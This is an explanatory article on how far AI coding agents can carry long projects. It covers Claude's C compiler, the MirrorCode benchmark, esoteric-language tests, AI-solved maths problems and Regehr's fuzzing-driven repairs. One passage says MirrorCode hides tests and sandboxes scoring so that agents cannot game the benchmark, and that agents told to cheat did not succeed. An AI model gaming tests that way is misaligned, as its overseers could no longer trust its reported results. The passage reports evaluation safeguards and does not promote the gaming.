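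Easy checking lets an agent reject bad ideas quickly, but the agent still has to think of good ones. In another trial, Greenblatt asked agents to improve something in AI research that experts had already optimised well. Results were again easy to check, but the agents made only as much progress as a strong human professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were bad at finding promising ideas and deciding which to pursue.

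### Are these really long tasks?

One commenter on the article questioned whether a project that takes a person months should count as a months-long task. The commenter proposed measuring how long each person would need to stay on the project if an unlimited supply of people could take turns. Someone rebuilding an existing program could pick a failing test, look at how the original behaves, write the missing piece and run the other tests to check that nothing else broke. The next person could do the same with another test and would need to know little about the first person's work. By this measure, the horizon on such projects might be a few days or a week.

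METR's definition of a task supports this objection. METR explains that solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could solve them in parallel. For METR, a typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

The compiler project fits the reader's description well because it used many short sessions. The agents got stuck at the Linux kernel because they could no longer split the work into separate pieces.

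The objection also explains the faults in programs that AI has rebuilt. A huge team of people who each knew little about the project would probably make many mistakes in whatever the tests didn't cover and write code that was hard to maintain. The rebuilt programs have roughly these faults. If AI succeeded more because the work was easy to divide than because of reinforcement learning, further training of the same kind will help less on work that is hard to divide.

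Greenblatt accepted much of this and agreed that the horizon may well be a few days by the reader's measure. But he said he had never assumed unlimited spending, only a budget between 1% and 100% of what people would cost, depending on the task. He also argued that a short horizon means more on the new measure than on the old one. If agents could match a team whose members each leave after a week, and whose total labour is capped at about a hundred times the normal amount, they could speed up AI research considerably. A one-week horizon on the old measure would matter much less. Agents may also become better than people at working this way, since they can leave notes for one another and take in written information very quickly.

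The reader agreed that dividing these particular projects might not slow the work much. The two therefore disagree little about what agents have done and more about what to expect on other projects, where the objection has more force. Someone who wants to know whether agents could handle a project will learn more by asking whether a stranger could pick up a piece of it, finish it within a week and test it separately than by asking how many months the whole project would take.

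### What kinds of software resist the loop?

Greenblatt says distributed and concurrent systems are harder to build by repeated small improvements. In a concurrent program, several parts run at the same time, and a fault may appear only when two of them act in an unlucky order. If that happens once in 10,000 runs, a test that runs the program 100 times will miss the fault 99% of the time, so an agent can't tell from a passing test whether its change helped. Claude's C compiler has a fault of this kind because it accepts the "_Atomic" keyword but ignores it.

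Agents face a different problem with software that depends on a clever algorithm, where even an excellent checker may not be enough. A test can show that a program for planning deliveries takes an hour when it should take a second, but it can't supply the faster method, and small changes to the slow method may never lead to it. Greenblatt's trial on AI research ran into much the same problem.

Taste is harder still, since no test measures it well. Greenblatt uses "taste and judgement" to mean making good decisions when the right answer isn't obvious, such as how to organise a program so people can change it later. He finds agents quite bad at this and says the weakness limits the quality of their code even when the specification is very clear. Lattner's criticism of the compiler's code generator is consistent with this. One possible reason is that taste in a field comes mainly from reinforcement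 learning in that field or from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Greenblatt thinks pretraining improves perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole.

The loop can also fail when each attempt is too expensive. A change to how a company trains its largest models may have a clear measure of success, but testing it can require an expensive training run, so an agent can't try hundreds of versions.

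Better checkers could help agents do well on more kinds of work. *VeriHarness* gives an AI checker a workspace, tools for gathering evidence and a library of checking methods that grows as the checker learns from its failures. Learning that started from a human-written library added 6.8 points on the APEX-Agents benchmark and 3.7 points on a spreadsheet benchmark. These gains are useful, but far smaller than those a nearly perfect test suite can give an agent that writes software.

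### Has Greenblatt's forecast for the end of 2026 held?

Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon would be years to decades on reasonably difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The 90% horizon would be much shorter, closer to hours or days than months.

By early December 2026, public results gave the forecast some support but did not settle whether it was right. Horizons on METR's own tasks had grown quickly. In January, Cotra expected them to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a one-in-five chance that they would exceed about 40. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or around 40 hours. Twenty times that is 800 hours, or roughly five months. A full year of work, about 2,000 hours,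 would require a factor of 50, and a decade would require 500. METR has also extended its task suite since April, so a factor that Greenblatt estimated using the old suite may no longer apply.

MirrorCode comes closer to the kind of task in the forecast. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a program in 14 hours for $251, and its version passed all but one of 2,001 tests. The same work would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks, according to Epoch AI. But agents haven't solved the whole benchmark, and even a perfect score wouldn't establish a horizon of years, let alone decades, because the hardest tasks would take a person months.

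*SWE-Marathon* found that leading agents in June 2026 solved fewer than 30% of its tasks, even though every task had an automatic checker. Those runs averaged 27 million tokens, while the compiler project used nearly eighty times as many. The agents may therefore have had much less room for trial and error than Greenblatt's forecast assumes.

A horizon of a year or more is therefore plausible on the most favourable tasks, but neither METR's suite nor MirrorCode contains enough work of that length to confirm it, and single successes such as the Bun rewrite can't confirm it either.

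Greenblatt also estimated that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the gap at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Naam's figures are for an 80% success rate and use horizons that he inferred from a general index of AI capability, so they aren't directly comparable with Greenblatt's. Still, they suggest that the gap is larger than Greenblatt thought.

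## How much of a result comes from the training data?

Agents do well on showcase tasks partly because their work can be checked automatically. Most of these tasks also resemble code in the model's training data, and some critics dismissed the C compiler because Claude had learned from existing compilers. If that training explains most of the result, the compiler is weak evidence of how well agents can build software unlike anything already published.

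### Copying, translation and general skill

Critics often run together three ways in which a model can use what it has learned. GCC, for example, contains code that replaces a multiplication by eight with a faster operation, moving the number's binary digits three places to the left. A model that has read GCC's source code could:

- copy the text, producing GCC's own lines again with few or no changes;
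- translate the design, writing new code in another programming language that follows the same steps and perhaps keeps the same names;
- apply general skill, working out the shortcut from a broad knowledge of binary numbers and processors.

An agent that can only copy fails when there is no original, while one that can translate is useful much more widely, because a lot of commercial programming consists of fitting known designs to new circumstances. Writing a program with no close predecessor requires general skill. The line between translation and general skill isn't sharp, since people and models both learn from examples.

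### What did Claude's compiler take from earlier ones?

GCC and LLVM consist mostly of C and C++ code, while Claude's compiler is in Rust, so the agents can't have copied much of it line by line. There is better evidence that they translated it. The compiler's intermediate representation has an instruction named GetElementPtr, which calculates where an item sits inside a larger data structure. Every C compiler has to calculate such addresses, but the name comes from LLVM, and the C language doesn't require it. Lattner also found Mem2Reg, LLVM's name for a step that moves variables out of memory, and concluded that Claude had in effect translated large parts of GCC and LLVM into Rust. That is an expert's impression from reading the code and its design documents, and Lattner gives no figure for how much was translated.

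Copied text is most likely to appear in the compiler's headers, because headers are written in C whatever language the compiler itself uses. Lattner mentions observers who found that some standard headers and utility code strongly resembled existing versions. But two people working independently would also produce similar headers, because the C standard and the operating system fix most of the names and values that a header must contain. Identical comments, or the same arbitrary order of declarations, would be much stronger evidence of copying.

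Lattner's reply that he too had learned from GCC is a good answer to the charge that Claude cheated, but it leaves open how much the compiler shows about Claude's ability to do other work. Clang was excellent evidence that Lattner could build another compiler and much weaker evidence that he could write flight-control software, and the same caution applies to Claude's compiler.

Compilers may also be unusually easy to learn from. Lattner points out that compiler engineers build in clear layers, name things consistently and can tell definitively whether the result works. He compares this to a model writing Shakespearean prose, which it can do because so much of its training text is by or about Shakespeare. He expects models to produce designs typical of what people have already written, and to struggle with new abstractions, which have no tests yet.

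### Was the compiler a "clean-room" implementation?

Carlini called the compiler a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access. The term comes from a procedure that companies use to make a compatible version of a rival's product without infringing its copyright. Copyright covers how a program is written but not what it does, so anyone may write a program that does the same thing, provided they don't copy the original. In a clean room, one team studies the original and describes its behaviour. A second team, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from that description. Phoenix Technologies did this in 1984 to produce software compatible with the BIOS, the start-up program of the IBM PC. The separation makes a claim of copying hard to support, though it doesn't give the new program a special legal status.

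Cutting off the internet achieves only part of this. It kept the agents from looking up GCC's source code or downloading a finished compiler, either of which would have made the demonstration worthless. But the model still had what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Claude was like a programmer who spent years reading GCC before working offline, and the traditional procedure would bar that programmer from the second team.

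A strict clean room would need a model trained without GCC, LLVM or anything derived from them, so "clean room" is an overstatement here, though "no internet access" is accurate. It is unsettled whether the law should require such a model, and Lattner thinks it is hard to describe systems that learn statistically from a vast body of earlier work within current legal frameworks.

### What happened when agents could not see the source code?

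MirrorCode is a benchmark that comes close to a clean room. An agent has to rebuild one of 25 command-line programs, which people operate by typing instructions. They range from small Unix utilities to cryptography tools and interpreters, which run code in a particular language. The agent gets the documentation, some example inputs and a copy of the original that it can run but not read. If the documentation doesn't explain how the program handles an empty file, the agent can run the original on one and see what it outputs.

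Each program comes with hundreds or thousands of tests, and the new version must reproduce the original's output and error messages exactly. The agent can score its work against the visible tests any number of times. Epoch AI holds back an average of 34% of the tests so that an agent can't pass by storing a list of expected answers. It also scores the finished program in a separate sandbox that doesn't contain the original, so that the new program can't send its input to the original and return the result. When Epoch AI explicitly instructed agents to cheat, none succeeded.

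Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild gotree, a toolkit for analysing evolutionary trees with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go. Epoch AI estimated that an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. Even at two 40-hour weeks, the cost comes to about $3 for each hour the engineer would have worked. The new version failed only one test, on an obscure command for editing dates. Epoch AI counts a program as solved only if every test passes, so gotree officially remains unsolved.

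The estimate of human time in that comparison is uncertain. In the Epoch AI podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Tom Adamczewski, one of MirrorCode's three authors, says the time estimates are guesses without data behind them. He calls his own estimate of several weeks for another program of about 16,000 lines "extremely speculative".

Across all models and attempts, agents rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly at least once, according to the MirrorCode paper, as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*. They passed more than 99% of the tests on four more and never reached 99% on the other four. One of the 17 was pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code, which the best models could not yet finish when Adamczewski recorded the podcast. Agents had the most trouble with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also did badly on a mathematics package and a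 library that authenticates email.

Those totals credit agents with their best attempt at each program, and the average is lower. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that when MirrorCode came out in June 2026, Opus 4.7 had a solve rate of 56%, GPT-5.5 had 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 32%. Even failed attempts usually passed at least 90% of the tests. The Decoder also reports that no model solved any program in the largest of the three size groups, which fits the paper's account only if pkl counts as medium-sized.

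The leaderboard Epoch AI now maintains has harder rules than the original study. It uses only the 15 medium and large programs, two of which are private. Agents rebuild each program in two languages, usually Go and Ada, and Ada has much less public code to learn from. That makes 30 tasks, with three runs at each and a limit of 10 billion tokens and seven days per run. These limits would have stopped one of the paper's longest runs, which lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The leaderboard's scores are therefore not comparable with the paper's. No model has yet solved the whole benchmark.

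Adamczewski attributes the agents' success to how precisely the tasks define what the program must do. An agent can always check what remains to be done, so it can keep working for many times the length of its context window. Few long projects are specified this precisely. METR staff had hoped that MirrorCode would ease the shortage of long tasks in their time-horizon suite, but its tasks were less representative of those already in the suite, and models had partly solved the benchmark before its developers had finished it. METR staff also point out that most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't fully self-contained. A MirrorCode agent, by contrast, has everything it needs from the start.

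### Did the agents remember the programs?

The original programs are open source, so the models have probably seen their code. To find out whether this mattered, Epoch AI checked for signs that the models remembered particular programs. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on programs that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation didn't dominate the results, though it can't rule out that memorisation contributed. Epoch AI also expects agents to show similar ability on code that no model has seen.

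The failures are good evidence that remembering a program isn't enough to rebuild it. They are much weaker evidence about how much remembering helps, because the programs best covered in the training data may also be the largest and hardest to rebuild. Suppose agents with no memory of any program would rebuild 70% of small, obscure ones and 30% of large, famous ones. If memory raised the figure for the famous programs to 50%, agents would still do better on the obscure ones, and memory would appear not to help even though it had added 20 percentage points.

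Researchers have usually screened for memorised code by measuring how closely a model's output matches the wording of its training data. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) study a kind of memorisation that such checks overlook. A model can reproduce the logic of a piece of code while writing it differently, which they call functional memorisation.

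The researchers get a cleaner measurement by comparing two versions of the model Olmo-3-32B, one that has trained on the target code and an earlier one that has not. They give each version the first line of a Python function, which contains its name and inputs, and have it write the rest. They then compare each result with the original, in both wording and behavior. If the version that trained on the code comes closer, the training is the likely reason. Outsiders can't do this with Claude or GPT models unless the companies give them two such versions.

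MirrorCode offers some protection against verbatim copying, because agents often write in a different programming language from the original. According to Clark, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree, a Go program, in several languages. They can't have done that just by repeating lines of Go, but they could have translated a design they remembered.

A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) argued that the agents didn't need to remember the particular programs, because most of the 25 are collections of standard functions, each with many examples in the training data. The reader added that writing such functions one at a time suits a language model perfectly. This description seems to fit a tool for selecting columns from a spreadsheet file. It fits pkl less well, because the parts of an interpreter have to work together and the agent must devise a structure for the whole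 program. The objection still matters because it applies equally to code that no model has seen. A private program made of familiar parts would pass every memorisation screen and still be close to the training data.

### How do agents do in programming languages they barely know?

A more direct way to test the role of training data is to keep the problem the same and vary how familiar the programming language is. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) does this with 80 short problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. To solve a problem, a model must pass all six of its tests. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript.

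The same problems then had to be solved in esoteric languages, which programmers invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight single-character commands for moving along a row of memory cells and changing their values. To print the letter A, a program has to get a cell to 65, the letter's code number, and then print it. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the computer can read in any direction. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count, and a Shakespeare program looks like a play script. GitHub, the main public site for code, has about 685,000 repositories labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare.

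Models scored no higher than 11.2% in any of the languages, even though they had the documentation for each one. Sharma and Chopra tried five ways of prompting them, some of which showed a model the errors and let it revise its program up to five times. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of only 0.8 percentage points. By itself, this would suggest that models can program only in languages that are common in their training data.

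A second study changed that picture. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems to agents that could save files, write other programs and run their code as often as they liked. An agent worked through all 80 problems in one session and could submit up to three answers to each. The six tests were hidden, and after a submission the agent learned only how many it had passed. Two models took part in both studies, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI:

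| Language | Public repositories | GPT-5.4, best of five prompting methods | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Kimi K2.5, best of five prompting methods | Kimi K2.5 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 learned nothing new about these languages between the two studies. With enough chances to test its work, it could make up for almost all of its lack of familiarity, while Kimi K2.5 mostly could not. The number of public repositories also poorly predicts which languages are hard. Brainfuck has by far the most of the four, yet it was the hardest for GPT-5.4, and Kimi K2.5 did much better in Whitespace than in Brainfuck.

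The strongest agents' results on Brainfuck and Befunge-98 are complicated by the fact that they often avoided writing in the unfamiliar language. They wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code, and corrected the Python when something went wrong. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program directly, which failed. It then wrote a generator whose 24,500-character output passed every test. Python let the agent name each memory cell instead of having to remember what each one held.

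When the researchers banned this technique, GPT-5.4's score on Brainfuck fell from 79 problems to 29, and Opus 4.6's from 64 to 27. Generators in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as those in Python, except that Opus 4.6 dropped to 55 with Rust. The agents therefore needed a language they knew well, but it didn't have to be Python. GPT-5.4 still solved 29 problems without a generator, compared with five in the first study, so the extra testing probably helped even when it had to write Brainfuck directly.

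Working code helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 much more than a description of the method did. The model solved 12 Brainfuck problems unaided and still solved 12 after the researchers described the generator method in words. It solved 64 when given a small library of ready-made Python parts for building generators, which contained no solutions to the problems. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 went only from 4 to 7 with the same library.

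These experiments also show that a model's score on familiar work can be a poor guide to how it does on unfamiliar work. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to popular Python projects, Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8% and Opus 4.6 scored 79.6%. On the four esoteric languages, Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3% and Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%.

However, the problems were ordinary, and the models had certainly seen many solutions to them in other languages, so the agents' task was closer to translation than to invention. Brainfuck is also awkward for people, so some of the drop from 79 to 29 must come from the language's design rather than a lack of examples. Testing a model on a language designed to be pleasant to use, with a specification published after the model's training ended, would separate the two causes.

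Testing models on private company code also rules out copying, but it introduces other difficulties. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from private code that the company licensed from other businesses. The tasks involve billing, taxes and each business's own rules, often across several connected services. The top-ranked model, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. A low score could come from any of these difficulties, so it can't show how much seeing the code in training would have helped.

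### What do the solved mathematical problems show?

The strongest evidence against a pure training-data explanation comes from problems that nobody had solved. In December 2026, Anthropic posted a paper by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, which concerns operators, rules that move the points of a space in a regular way. Spinning a globe, for example, moves most points but leaves its axis in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operator of a certain kind on a Hilbert space, a type of space with infinitely many dimensions, has an invariant subspace, and Claude constructed an operator of that kind that has none.

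A month earlier, the start-up Physical Superintelligence had used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The result means that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need.

Both problems had exact statements, and computer programs have checked both proofs. In this respect the problems resemble a compiler with an excellent test suite. But no model could have copied a solution, because none existed. Specialists had followed both problems for so long that they are unlikely to have overlooked an old solution, as might happen with an obscure puzzle.

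Translation may explain parts of each proof, but it can't explain the whole of either, because the training data didn't contain the answers. In the 1970s and 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators without invariant subspaces on other kinds of infinite-dimensional space. A model could learn from their papers and from decades of partial results, but it would still have to find the step that everyone else had missed.

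Easy checking also does less to guide an agent in mathematics than in software. A test suite may show that a compiler now passes 91% of tests instead of 90%, so the agent knows its last change helped. A proof checker can confirm that each of 50 steps is valid even if they bring the agent no closer to a proof. The agents must have had some way of choosing promising approaches, an ability Greenblatt found lacking in his trial on AI research in the spring. The models that solved these problems were newer and stronger than those he tested, so the findings don't contradict each other.

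Lattner argues that new ideas have no test suite. This is true of a new way to organise compilers, whose value may take years to become clear. But a new idea for proving a theorem that somebody has already stated can be tested, because the finished proof either passes a proof checker or fails.

An unsolved problem may not be very hard. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) reports that the model appears to have solved a 370-year-old cipher of just 64 numbers in less than a day. There was no known answer to memorise, but Jaff calls the solution embarrassing for humans in hindsight, which suggests that people had missed something fairly simple. Problems that are unsolved, interesting and easy to check are also unusual. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's work on benchmarks, says on its podcast that finding them is the main bottleneck in building a benchmark of open mathematical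 problems. And since companies needn't report failures, the two proofs don't show how often such attempts succeed.

They do show that a task can be easy to check without having a solution in the training data. The two properties need separate judgements:

| | Close to the training data | Further from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | C compiler; most of MirrorCode | Programs in rare languages; open mathematical problems |
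| Hard to check | A well-organised code generator | A new direction for research |

The code generator is the most informative of these cases for the compiler project. LLVM includes a carefully designed one, and Claude reproduced other parts of LLVM down to their names, yet its code generator was the "toy" that Lattner criticised. Knowing a good design evidently wasn't enough to make the agents use it when no test required it. Once GPT-5.4 could run its programs freely, it almost mastered languages it had rarely seen. On this limited evidence, being able to check their work helps agents more than being familiar with it.

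## Why is the last part of the work harder than the first 90 percent?

According to an old programming joke, the first 90 percent of the code takes the first 90 percent of the development time, and the last 10 percent takes "the other 90 percent". Bentley, in his September 1985 magazine column *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science*, credits the line to Tom Cargill of Bell Labs and prints it as the "Rule of Credibility". That name never caught on, according to the glossary entry *Ninety-Ninety Rule*, and programmers now call it the ninety-ninety rule. Taken literally, the rule means that a project that looks 90 percent complete is only halfway through its development time.

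The rule isn't a measurement, and Bentley advises readers to take all the column's sayings with a grain of salt. But work on C tends to support it. Regehr (2026), a computer scientist whose group builds compiler-testing tools, quotes George Necula on writing CIL, a program that reads and analyses C code. Necula expected it to take two weeks and was still fixing bugs exactly a year later, because the language had so many "dark corners".

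Claude's C compiler passed 99% of most test suites within two weeks. Carlini, a former penetration tester, warns that when an autonomous system's work passes tests, people can easily assume the job is done, though it seldom is. After Anthropic released the code, outsiders could check how much work remained.

### Which faults are left at the end?

Testing removes the common faults first. If a fault affects one program in ten, the first few dozen tests will almost certainly expose it. If it affects one program in 10,000, a suite of 1,000 programs has only about a 10% chance of exposing it. So after long testing and repair, most of the remaining faults are rare. Bentley describes how the programmer Vic Vyssotsky spent a week in the early 1960s speeding up part of a Fortran compiler and introduced a bug. The bug went unnoticed for two years because none of more than 100,000 compilations had used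 that part.

Some faults also appear only when two parts of a program interact in a particular way. Claude's compiler has fifteen optimisation passes, which make 105 possible pairs. A test that runs each pass separately can miss a fault that only a pair produces.

Repairs themselves become riskier as more code comes to depend on each part. Suppose each repair introduces r new faults on average. Getting rid of one fault, along with all the faults that its repair leads to, then takes this many repairs:

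1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If each repair introduces r new faults on average, clearing one fault takes 1/(1 − r) repairs in total. That is 1.1 repairs at r = 0.1, two at 0.5, and ten at 0.9. If r reaches 1, the work never ends, however fast the agents are. Carlini does not report r, but says that new features and fixes near the end "frequently broke existing functionality", so r had probably become large. The stricter tests Carlini added could lower r only for the functions they covered.

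The tests miss other late problems because nobody wrote down what users expect. Within hours of the release, a user reported that the "Hello world" program in the project's instructions would not compile on a fresh installation of Fedora or Ubuntu, two common versions of Linux. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) explains that Claude's compiler was looking in the wrong folders for two standard headers that come with a compiler. The agents had presumably worked on a machine where the compiler could find them.

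### How did Regehr look for miscompilations?

A missing header at least produces an error message, but a miscompilation, where the compiler produces a program that behaves wrongly, gives no warning. The programmer may spend days looking for a mistake in correct code.

Compiler researchers look for miscompilations by random program testing, or fuzzing, in which a computer generates large numbers of programs that no person would think of writing. Bentley's column quotes Dennis Ritchie, who created C, as observing that computer-generated inputs usually stress a program made for people "beyond the breaking point".

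The tester needs a way to check each random program's output. Regehr's group has produced two generators that handle this differently. YARPGen computes the right output as it writes the program. Csmith can't do this, so the tester compiles its programs with two compilers, or with two settings of the same compiler, and compares the results. If they differ, at least one is wrong. This works only if the program has a definite meaning, but C leaves some behaviour undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, and a compiler may then do anything.

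Regehr had taken little interest in Claude's compiler until someone posted fuzzing results on the project's GitHub page. The compiler had miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. In March 2026, Regehr published an experiment on how much work it would take to do better.

Regehr ran YARPGen and the compiler in a loop until the compiler miscompiled a program. Random programs are long and hard to read, so a tool called C-Vise cut the program down, usually to a few lines that still triggered the fault. Regehr gave those lines to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.3-Codex, and asked it to repair the compiler and add a test that would catch the fault if it returned. Then the loop started again. Regehr knows no Rust and gave Codex no guidance beyond the short programs, though GCC and LLVM were available for comparison.

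After 11 repairs, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs produced no miscompilations. Regehr then switched to Csmith, and a second overnight run of about the same size produced none either. Codex had gone badly wrong only once, when C-Vise had cut a program down so far that its behaviour was undefined and there was no fault to repair. Regehr noticed and threw the work away.

### One of the bugs

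In one of the short programs, the variable a is an unsigned integer, a type that can't be negative, and holds 3,357,492,005. The program divides it by 3 in this line:

`b = a / (long)3;`

C drops the remainder, so the program should print 1,119,164,001. Claude's compiler got it wrong.

Regehr doesn't say what the program printed or which repair fixed it, but one of Codex's summaries fits well. Division is slow, so compilers often replace division by a fixed number with a multiplication. To divide a signed 32-bit integer, which can be negative and can't exceed 2,147,483,647, by 3, they commonly multiply it by 1,431,655,766 and drop the last 32 binary digits, with a small correction for negative numbers. Claude's compiler also used a shortcut meant for signed integers on unsigned ones, which can be about twice as large. For the number in this program, the multiplication gives 1,119,164,002,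 which is one too high.

In another bug, the compiler could treat the negative of an unsigned 8 as −8. In C, the correct result is 4,294,967,288, because unsigned integers wrap around to their largest value when they go below zero.

According to Codex's summaries, ten of the 11 bugs concerned the size or sign of an integer. Regehr says they are mostly the mistakes of someone who implements C "without reading the standard closely and carefully", and doesn't think the group ever found a similar bug in GCC. In mature compilers, random testing mostly finds bugs in the optimiser, where the reasoning is much more complicated. Seven of the 11 repairs to Claude's compiler were also in optimisation passes, but the underlying mistakes were elementary.

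### What do 200,000 clean tests show?

Before the repairs, the compiler passed 99% of most test suites but failed on about 14% of random programs generated by Csmith and 5% of those generated by YARPGen. The agents had spent two weeks fixing whatever the test suites exposed, so the 99% largely measured how well they had done that. It was a poor guide to how the compiler would handle other programs, and the compiler still made errors in arithmetic as basic as division by three.

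The repairs, however, applied well beyond the programs that prompted them. All 11 were prompted by YARPGen's programs, so Csmith served as a held-out test, and the failures on its programs disappeared too. If Codex had only patched individual cases, Csmith would have kept finding faults. Regehr had half expected clumsy patches that led towards chaos, and stresses that a compiler built this way could have been so specialised for its own tests that nobody could extend it to C in general. Lattner had a similar worry. The experiment is good evidence against such overspecialisation for the part of the language that the two generators cover.

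A run with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If a compiler gets a share p of such programs wrong, the chance that n of them in a row come out right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

With n = 200,000, p is 0.000015, or 1.5 in 100,000. So each generator's failure rate fell by a factor of at least a thousand.

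That limit holds only for programs like the generator's, and real programs are very different. *CCC vs GCC* counts 2,844 C files in a standard build of the Linux kernel for x86. If the original compiler had miscompiled 5% of them, about 140 files would have been wrong, and the kernel could hardly have started. Ordinary code evidently tests integer arithmetic much less heavily than YARPGen does. It also uses features that a generator may never include. For example, Claude's compiler ignores the "_Atomic" keyword, and random programs cannot expose this if none of them has two parts running at the same time.

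A clean run can be misleading. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) report that Csmith had almost stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM before other techniques found large numbers of them. A generator stops finding bugs because its biases keep it from testing parts of the compiler, so Regehr expects Claude's compiler to have more basic bugs that the two tools can't reach.

However, no compiler of this size is free of bugs. RISE, an industry project for RISC-V software, continuously runs Csmith and YARPGen on GCC and still finds bugs that GCC's own test suite misses. Lebar (2026), who has worked on compilers at Google and OpenAI, spent more than $10,000 in one afternoon on AI agents that looked for bugs in LLVM. The agents found hundreds of plausible bugs, including many miscompilations.

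Lebar's result also helps show how much the agents needed Regehr. Carlini's agents had worked for two weeks without finding basic errors that Codex could repair once Regehr supplied a way to find them. The tools Regehr used are largely automatic, and an agent could probably run the whole loop if somebody told it to, but it took an expert to choose the method and spot the program with undefined behavior. By the end of May, agents were finding hundreds of compiler bugs, though again a compiler expert had told them to look. Lebar's first trials with the next Claude model, Opus 4.8, and a new mode of Claude Code suggested that the cost of finding each serious bug might already have fallen to about a fifth of what it had been.

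### Does the compiler reject broken programs?

Csmith and YARPGen produce only valid programs, so they can't test whether a compiler notices mistakes. *Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC* first tried valid code, including floating-point arithmetic, functions with a variable number of arguments and several features of the 2011 C standard, and the results matched GCC's. It then gave both compilers six programs with deliberate errors:

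| Error | Claude's compiler | GCC |
|---|---|---|
| Missing semicolon | Error, with a suggested fix | Error |
| Undeclared variable | Error | Error |
| Text stored in an integer variable | Nothing | Warning |
| Too many arguments to a function | Nothing | Error |
| Function with no return type | Nothing | Warning |
| Same variable defined twice | Nothing | Error |

In the last four cases, Claude's compiler produced a program without reporting an error. Six programs are too few to show how often this happens, but other testers found the same weakness. The compiler writer behind Shape of Code tried examples from a book on the C standard. Claude's compiler handled many rare features correctly but missed many of the errors that the standard requires a compiler to report. It even accepted arithmetic on whole structures (bundles of several variables).

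*Shape of Code* attributes the missing checks to the training data. Published source code nearly always compiles, so a model sees few examples of the errors that a compiler must catch. That may be part of the reason, but Claude has also learned from LLVM, whose source code contains these checks, and from the many web pages where programmers post broken code and ask what the error message means. The project's tests seem a better explanation, because a compiler that never reports a type error can still pass any test that only compares a valid program's output. *Shape of Code* notes that a free test suite covers the 80 relevant clauses of the standard. With those tests in the harness, the agents might well have written the missing checks, just as Codex repaired the arithmetic.

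### How slow are the compiled programs?

Carlini had said that the compiler's output was slower than GCC's even with GCC's optimisations off. Outsiders then published figures that range from slightly faster than GCC to 158,000 times slower. They differ so much because they measure different things:

| What was timed | GCC's optimisation | Running time compared with GCC |
|---|---|---|
| One SQLite query | Off | 158,000 times |
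| 42 SQLite operations | On | 1,242 times |
| 42 SQLite operations | Off | 737 times |
| Small program with 32 variables | On | 42 times |
| Small program with 32 variables | Off | 4.2 times |
| Simulated Turing machine | On | 2.8 times |
| Simulated Turing machine | Off | About 0.9 times |

The first five figures come from *CCC vs GCC*, which appeared three days after Anthropic's announcement. Its benchmark compiled SQLite with each compiler and ran the same 42 database operations on both builds. The build from Claude's compiler gave correct results and passed five tests designed to make it crash, but it took 2 hours and 6 minutes, compared with 10.3 seconds for GCC's unoptimised build.

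Nearly all of that time went to a single query, which looks for rows in one table whose value doesn't appear in another. It took 7,432 seconds with Claude's compiler and 0.047 with GCC. Claude's version used 7,518 seconds of processor time in total, so the other 41 operations took about 86 seconds, roughly nine times as long as with GCC. Two more queries took 68 of those 86 seconds. On the remaining 39 operations, Claude's version took perhaps twice as long as GCC's. The figure of 737 is accurate for this run but is a poor guide to how slow SQLite would be in ordinary use.

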